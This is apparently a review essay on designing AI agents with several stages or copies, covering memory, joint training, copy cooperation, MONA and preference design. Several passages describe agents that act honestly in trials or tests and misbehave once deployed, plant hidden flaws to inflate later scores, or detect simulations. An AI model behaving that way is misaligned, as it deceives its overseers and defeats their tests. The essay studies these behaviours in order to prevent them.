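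Memory can be costly when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that a customer tries out before trusting it with her money. If the bot cheats during the trial, she leaves. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the bot gets 2 for investing her money honestly, 3 for stealing it and nothing for cheating in the trial. If it can't tell whether the trial is over, and is honest with probability p each time, it expects

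3p(1 − p) + 2p² = 3p − p²

This is highest at p = 1, so the bot is always honest and the customer can trust it. A bot that remembers the trial would behave honestly during it and then steal the money. The customer would foresee this and walk away, leaving both worse off.

Forgetting can also protect secrets. An inventor who wants funding may have to reveal an idea to an investor, who could then copy it. Tewolde and colleagues mention research on delegating the investor's decision to an AI agent that forgets.

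### Training all the stages together

Improving one stage at a time may not get a learner out of a poor equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) considers identical players who share one policy and one payoff. It proves that if no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, no change to a single player's policy, however large, raises it either.

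As with the absent-minded driver, when all copies shift their policy very slightly, the shift almost never changes more than one act. So if one copy could gain by changing alone, a small shift by all of them would also be an improvement. Once training has found a policy that no small shift improves, retraining one copy can't help, and any further improvement requires at least two copies to change together.

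The training procedure therefore has to score the whole episode and compare joint policies that are far apart, which it can do by running from several starting policies. Emmons and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. A single run found the best known policy between 24% and 93% of the time, depending on the game's type and size, while the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. These rates may be too high, because the true optimum was unknown and they used the best of 20 attempts as the standard.

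In the matching problem, a random start leads to A a third of the time, so the chance that ten independent starts all lead there is only 1 in 59,049. But restarts can be much less reliable in Tewolde and colleagues' problem, where the agent's expected payoff is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1, ten random starts all miss the best policy 10% of the time when k = 10 and 79% of the time when k = 100. Each extra start also requires another training run.

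A good shared policy may also be fragile if the copies can edit themselves separately. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, two identical self-driving taxis can each take one group of passengers home or another group to work. The payoff is 2 if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same one. The best policy they can share is for each to toss a coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to go home, the other does best by always going to work. In 36% to 60% of the games with random payoffs, depending on their size, the best shared policy was unstable in this way. Labelling the taxis would solve their problem by letting the designer send taxi 1 home and taxi 2 to work, for a payoff of 2.

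### Policies for predictors and copies

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) points out that whoever writes the algorithm for several agents has a strong ability to commit them to a course of action and might as well use it. The paper's example is two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Each car does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. A manufacturer can get the better result by writing defensive driving into the shared program. Even causal decision theory (CDT) recommends this, because the program causes both cars' behaviour.

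This remedy requires the designer to foresee the problem and act before anyone predicts or copies the agent. She chooses when she knows least about the agent's future, and the policy helps only if later stages keep it. She might instead give the agent a rule that takes into account the dependence between its own choice and those of its copies and predictors. Each car would then reason that the other runs the same algorithm and will make the same choice, so it would drive defensively without an explicit instruction.

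Conitzer finds this idea promising but thinks FDT takes it too far. He imagines a perfect predictor that gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would otherwise cause a disaster costing everyone the equivalent of $1,000. FDT tells the agent to cause the disaster if it isn't paid, even if it learns of the game only after the predictor has decided. A defender of FDT could reply that a perfect predictor would have paid such an agent, so the disaster would never happen. But if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the policy nets the agent $89 on average and causes the disaster in one game out of a hundred. The agent may accept this trade, though other people bear much of the harm.

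He also rejects EDT because he had shown that it would lose bets in versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem. He suggests starting with more limited theories for particular settings. For example, programs that schedule security patrols already compute the best randomised plan to commit to.

### Limits and tests for edits

A designer can try to contain optimisation errors by allowing only small edits and testing each one before the agent adopts it. Wang and colleagues proved that a version of this works for learning if the tests use fresh data and the designer also limits the capacity of the agent's predictors. Nobody has shown that it prevents the exponential growth of errors described in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. It may not, because, as that paper notes, even an agent with a limited ability to edit itself may be able to change almost anything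 given enough time.

Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a successor works perfectly unless it makes a particular observation at the first step, after which it earns no more reward. The chance of this observation is one in a thousand. With a discount factor of 0.9, the failure removes 9 of a possible 10 units of discounted reward, but the expected loss is only 0.009. An agent that tolerates losses of up to 0.01 could install this successor. A designer who ran a thousand independent trials would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the failure.

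Limits on the size of edits can also keep an agent in a poor equilibrium. In the matching problem, an agent that always chooses A does worse after any edit that raises its chance of choosing B to less than two-thirds, so small edits fail a test that requires improvement.

### The remedies applied to two problems

The matching problem and the copying problem both have an outcome worth 2 that the agent can miss. In the matching problem, the stages can both choose A instead of B. In the copying problem, two copies of a CDT agent both defect instead of cooperating, because a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other copy with nothing. Suppose the agent now gets 1 in each problem, and the designer adds one remedy at a time. For training, suppose she initializes the policy randomly.

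| Remedy | Matching problem | Copying problem |
|---|---|---|
| **One utility function** | Does nothing, since the stages already share one | Restores 2 if each copy values the total payoff |
| **Consistent discounting** | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| **Memory of earlier acts** | Restores 2 if the second stage would match a B | Does nothing |
| **Position labels alone** | Do nothing | Do nothing |
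| **Shared random signal alone** | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| **Joint training, one start** | Restores 2 two-thirds of the time | Restores 2 |
| **Joint training, ten starts** | Restores 2 almost always | Restores 2 |
| **Policy settled in advance** | Restores 2 | Restores 2 |
| **Rule that counts the dependence** | Restores 2 | Restores 2 |
| **Small edits with tests** | Do nothing | Restore 2 if each edit changes both copies |

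A copy that values the total payoff cooperates even under CDT, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 3 if it defects. Joint training leads to cooperation from any starting point in the copying problem. Two copies that both cooperate with probability q expect 1 + q each, so every small increase in q raises both copies' expected payoffs. But if the designer tests a cooperative edit on one copy while the other keeps defecting, the edit lowers that copy's payoff from 1 to 0 and fails the test.

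Labels and signals alone don't prevent inefficient equilibria, because the stages can still settle on A, and the copies can still settle on defection, whatever the label or signal. They help when stages need to act differently from one another, as the taxis do, or to coordinate their actions while remaining unpredictable.

### When designers don't want stages to cooperate

A result that is efficient for an agent's stages can be bad for the people the agent serves. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average 0. Predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. This distorted prediction adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the first number's variance from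 the next round's error. If that variance is above 0.25, the stages as a group do better by making distorted predictions.

A designer who wants honest predictions would therefore prefer each stage to ignore its successors. Training on whole episodes, or anything else that rewards a stage for its successors' results, is the wrong choice for this purpose. In this test too, ordinary training produced the behaviour the designers wanted, but population-based training could bring back the distortion. Context swapping prevented the distortion here but not in the simulated news service.

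Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a recommender's incentive to change its users and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They generally prefer the first, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

However, short-sighted agents may be of little use for long tasks. *MONA* (2025) addresses this by combining short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval. The agent maximises only the reward for its present step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

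Suppose an agent can begin a task with honest groundwork or with a hidden flaw that will inflate its later score. The overseer gives the groundwork 5 and the flaw 1, and the second step scores 5 after the groundwork or 10 after the flaw. An agent that maximises the total prefers the flaw, by 11 to 10. An agent trained by this method compares only the first-step scores, 5 and 1, and does the groundwork. The overseer must not base her approval on what actually happens later, because that would again reward the agent for manipulating the results. The agent's foresight is therefore only as good as hers, and *MONA* acknowledges that steps with long or far-reaching effects are very hard to evaluate.

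Memory and labels can also work against the designer. In the simplest simulation problem from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent that can't distinguish tests from real use can expect a payoff of at most 2.43. If it had labels, it could behave well in every test, misbehave once deployed and always get 10. The designer would then learn nothing from the tests. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness by fitting some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests.

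Designers may not be able to withhold this information from a capable agent. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers the objection that such an agent could always find out whether it was in a simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment. It treats the objection as serious but suggests that, at least under certain conditions, a simulation could be indistinguishable from reality in practice.

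### Preferences, beliefs and boundaries as design choices

Economists usually take an agent's preferences, beliefs and identity as given, but Conitzer argues that designers of artificial agents have to choose all three. A designer who finds a bad equilibrium can therefore consider giving the agent's stages different preferences, or not making them separate players. Conitzer's paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a finished method.

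Choosing preferences is difficult when an agent serves several people. Conitzer suggests asking each person for relative judgements, such as how many units of B are worth one unit of A. If a person values one A at x units of B, and one B at y units of C, they should value one A at x × y units of C. Simple averaging can break this rule. Suppose one person gives all three rates as 1, and another values an A at 3 Bs, a B at 3 Cs and an A at 9 Cs. Both people are consistent, but the average rates are 2, 2 and 5, and the rule requires the last to be 2 × 2 = 4. The designer needs a way of combining the judgements that keeps them consistent before she can give every stage the same utility function.

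How an agent forms beliefs can also be a design choice, because when an agent forgets, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what it should believe. Conitzer describes a car with an AI system that takes over in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the system takes over, a thirder would say that the driver is careful with probability 1/3, and a halfer would say 1/2.

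The absent-minded driver reached the best policy with either kind of belief, as long as the belief was paired with the right decision theory. Conitzer suggests that designers may not need to settle which belief is correct. Designers could also skip beliefs and compare whole policies, but in complex environments it often helps to work out what is true before deciding what to do.

The most unusual design choice may be where to draw the boundaries between agents. Cars of the same make may share data and receive the same software updates, so in many ways they are parts of one system. If the manufacturer treats the whole fleet as one agent, the conflict between two cars that meet on the road disappears, and the fleet drives defensively. The boundaries can also differ by function. Cars could share all their data but put their own passengers first, or they could treat everyone equally but keep their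 data private. Erasing a machine's memory when it starts to serve a new user divides one agent into several.

Owners may not accept cars that treat the fleet as one agent, even if that is efficient for the cars. Conitzer cites research suggesting that people are unlikely to buy cars that don't put their occupants first, so selfish cars might save more lives than impartial ones if more people bought them. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per million journeys, selfish automated cars cause 2 and impartial ones cause 1. If 80% of people would use selfish cars but only 20% would use impartial ones, and everyone else kept driving, offering selfish cars would result in 3.6 deaths per million journeys, compared with 8.2 for impartial ones.
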